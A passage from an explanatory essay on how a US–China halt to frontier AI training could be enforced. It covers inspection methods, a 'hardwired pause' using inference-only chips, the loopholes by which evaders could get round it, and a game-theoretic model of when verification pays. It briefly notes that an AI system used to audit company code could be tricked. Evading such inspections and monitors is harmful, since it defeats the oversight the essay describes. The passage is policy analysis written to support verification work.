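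Scher and colleagues would restrict research instead, although they say this is normally a bad idea. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself, according to one estimate they cite. Someone might even find a different approach that needs little computing. Their restrictions would cover research on more capable general AI and on ways of evading the inspectors, such as spreading a training run across many small sites. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

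Progress would probably slow under a halt even if some researchers ignored the law. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important innovations help much more at large scale, so researchers who couldn't run large experiments would struggle to tell which ideas were worth pursuing. Money and talent would also move elsewhere, as Heninger expects. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, speculates that making the research a crime would reduce effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. Progress might fall by less than effort, since rival laboratories now duplicate much of one another's work.

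There is also evidence that progress could continue without large clusters. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project could run copies of an existing model instead of recruiting scientists.

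### What inspectors could check, and the cost to freedom

Scher lists 28 methods of enforcing limits on research. Some would intrude very little. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Auditors could work full time inside AI companies, much as federal inspectors have at every American nuclear plant since 1978.

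Other methods would let inspectors see much more. They could have an AI system read a company's code and experiment logs and report only signs of forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. But they would have to make sure that the system was given all the code and that nobody had tricked it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes letting American and Chinese inspectors into the leading companies and giving them read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. That would probably make large violations at those companies hard to hide. It would also let each country's officials read the internal messages of the other's AI companies, which both governments would be reluctant to allow.

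The most intrusive methods target individuals. Scher lists monitoring software on researchers' work devices, interviews, sting operations, international search warrants, and official review of papers before publication. He also lists lie detectors, although he notes that scientists have not established whether these work for screening. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so most citizens would never meet an inspector. But a researcher with a promising idea about statistics might need permission to test or publish it, and officials would have to judge whether it could improve AI in general. The United States already restricts some publication of nuclear research, but AI overlaps with far more of ordinary science.

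Inspectors might catch few small projects even with these powers, which governments may hesitate to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. The fear of prison and the loss of funding would probably matter more to most researchers than the inspectors.

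### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a different way of enforcing a halt, which would change the chips themselves. One of them, the AI researcher David Krueger, explains it in an article after the midterm elections, which he thinks showed that voters want a pause on AI itself (Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*). They call it a "hardwired" pause, and it has four steps:

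1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. Governments find and register the existing chips, and inspectors check that their owners use them only for inference.
3. Factories start making inference-only chips.
4. As these become plentiful, owners retire the old chips.

In the first months, before inspectors had better tools, a government could order companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests this as a stopgap.

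An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs, so a thief or smuggler with thousands of them would gain little. The designers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety tests. A manufacturer can go further and build a model's weights into the wiring, where nobody can change them. The company Taalas already makes such chips. According to the newsletter article *AI baked into silicon*, it has to alter only two of about 100 metal layers to make a chip for a different model, which takes about two months. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers in China, including some at the chip company Cambricon, describes a similar design, so hardwired chips would not depend on American technology alone.

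Few customers now want chips with an AI model built into them, because a better model soon replaces it. A halt would remove that problem and leave room for the use of AI to grow. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Scientists who needed training-capable chips could use them at internationally supervised sites if they declared what they were doing.

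Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible, but Eichengreen and colleagues believe this one could last a decade or more. To go well beyond Astra, an evader would need to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending the chips were serving customers. Evasion would become harder over time because there would be no new training-capable chips and fewer old ones each year. Krueger says his team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian's main reason is that businesses report such expensive purchases to get tax deductions. That is a good argument about companies, but it doesn't apply to a government hiding its own chips, because governments don't file for tax deductions.

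Finding 99.9% of the chips that can train frontier models would prevent a quick breakout, but a slow one would still be possible. If the world has 20 million such chips, the missing 0.1% would be 20,000, a fifth of what Astra needed. A single evader who held all of them could repeat Astra's training in about two years with today's methods, and sooner with better ones.

Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a developer could then repeat Astra's training on 16 H100s in about a month, and the chip controls would be almost useless. If it improved 1.5-fold a year, the same 16 chips would need more than 80 years. A ten-year pause therefore seems possible only if the lack of training chips, or a limit on research, greatly slows progress in training efficiency.

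### Objections from engineers and economists

The most direct technical objection is that people might train AI on inference chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some existing inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could probably be adapted for training without much effort. Manufacturers would have to deliberately make future chips bad at training, and evaders would work hard to get around this. The same report rates the idea as moderately feasible within one to four years. Building a model's weights into the chip's wiring seems the best answer, since no software can rewrite them.

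Reinforcement learning could create another loophole. Much of its computing goes into inference, because the model has to attempt each task many times before the developer adjusts its weights. An evader with a small number of hidden training chips could therefore use a large legal fleet of inference chips to generate the attempts. Chips that run only approved models would prevent this, because they would not run the adjusted weights. But they would not stop someone from secretly training another model on text from an approved one, or stop companies from getting more out of an approved model by running it longer or connecting it to better tools.

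Building a model into a chip's wiring also makes dangerous flaws harder to fix, because the developer could not correct the weights and might have to replace every chip. Taalas can switch models by changing two layers of the chip. A factory could do the same to produce a forbidden model, so inspectors would have to check every design.

The commercial benefits may also be smaller than the chips' speed implies. Techzine points out that waiting for web pages and other software often isn't the main delay for agents today, but it would matter far more if a chip produced thousands of words a second.

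In the English version of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. They also doubt whether American and Chinese leaders would have the patience to sustain the pause. Krueger says the pause would not wreck the American economy. That seems plausible for the business of running existing models, but investors have also paid for chips and data centres because they expected much better models, and many of those investors would lose money.

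Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes slowing AI at all. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice to "run as fast as you can". His opposition is unsurprising, since Nvidia makes most of the chips that the pause would phase out, but it matters because governments would have to win chip companies' cooperation or be willing to overrule them. Fist, Khan and colleagues are less opposed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly, but they still want the United States to develop tools for verifying an agreement in case it needs one.

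### Whether a rival would go ahead

Opponents of a halt often say that China would carry on if the United States stopped. Americans would then give up their lead and still face the danger of a Chinese superintelligence. This is a strong argument against a long American halt without an agreement. Scher and colleagues accept it, and estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone. If China stopped too but nobody else did, they think the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

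The objection is weaker against a short halt or a slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Chinese companies learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes smuggle chips or steal secrets. When American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy, so they slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

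Under both the draft treaty and the hardwired pause, each country stops only if it can see that the other has, so the United States would not have to stop for long on its own. Critics can still reply that China might sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A large training run leaves far more evidence than a germ laboratory, including chip purchases, heat and electricity use. But a government that thought AGI would be decisive would try harder to hide its training run, and inspectors would have to find it in time for the other side to respond.

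### When restraint pays

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause their work on capabilities. If the follower secretly resumes, it catches up in 12 months rather than six, because it can no longer learn from new advances by the leader. The leader has those 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own work.

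Gan assumes that a government values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and that two countries share control equally unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, for example, each receives 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Here is what one country receives in each case, before paying for inspections:

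| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| You advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and receive 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would each receive if both halted. With inspections, a country that cheats receives 1.0 if its rival discovers the cheating in time and restarts, and 3.2 otherwise. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

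When less time is available, inspections have to be more intensive to keep that chance at 32%, so they cost more. No country will accept inspections that cost it more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Under Gan's cost assumption, inspections stop being worthwhile when less than 6.9 months is available.

It falls because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster. The time shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. It passes 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that the agreement no longer pays for both sides. Gan also calculates how this date would change:

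| Change | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never pays |

These dates depend heavily on assumptions. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and different values can change the results completely. If survival is worth 4 and control 1, mutual restraint scores 3.85 and secret cheating only 3.2, so no country gains by cheating. A country would do better to pause even if its rival advanced, scoring 3.0 rather than 1.9. As in Grace's games, much depends on how governments weigh winning against surviving.

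The model may also make an agreement look easier than it would be. It includes the cost of inspections but not the risk that they would reveal secrets. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Even with inspections, both countries might race simply because each expects the other to.

But a follower would need less time to catch up after a longer pause mainly because chips keep accumulating, and the hardwired pause would stop that. If computing power for training stayed constant, the follower would still need about a year to catch up however long the pause had lasted, unless its methods improved. Gan's result is therefore a good argument for including chip production in any agreement meant to last more than a year or two.

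### Where governments stand

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has agreed to halt or slow frontier AI. President Trump wants to encourage the technology, and in September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed the American companies' calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic". Chinese leaders have some reason to be suspicious, since the American companies are asking for a slowdown while those companies are ahead.

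The United States and China have reached a narrower agreement than a halt to AI training. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up very little, because neither wanted to hand that decision to AI, and the agreement included no means of verification.

The UN couldn't impose a halt without the consent of the United States and China, because either could veto a binding order from the Security Council. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting where governments discuss how to govern it. The panel could help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, but it can't order anyone to stop.

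Pressure for an agreement has come partly from inside the industry. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies had signed the July letter on pacing the frontier by the end of that month. Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the hardwired pause plan, told Nautilus that political willingness may be the hardest part, but that it could change within months if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled important infrastructure.

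Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their whole treaty at once. They suggest starting with measures that let each side see more of what the other is doing, then adding limits as trust and concern grow. Fithian says the inspection tools will probably take some time to become reliable, so if governments wait for a crisis to fund them, they may want a halt before they can verify one.
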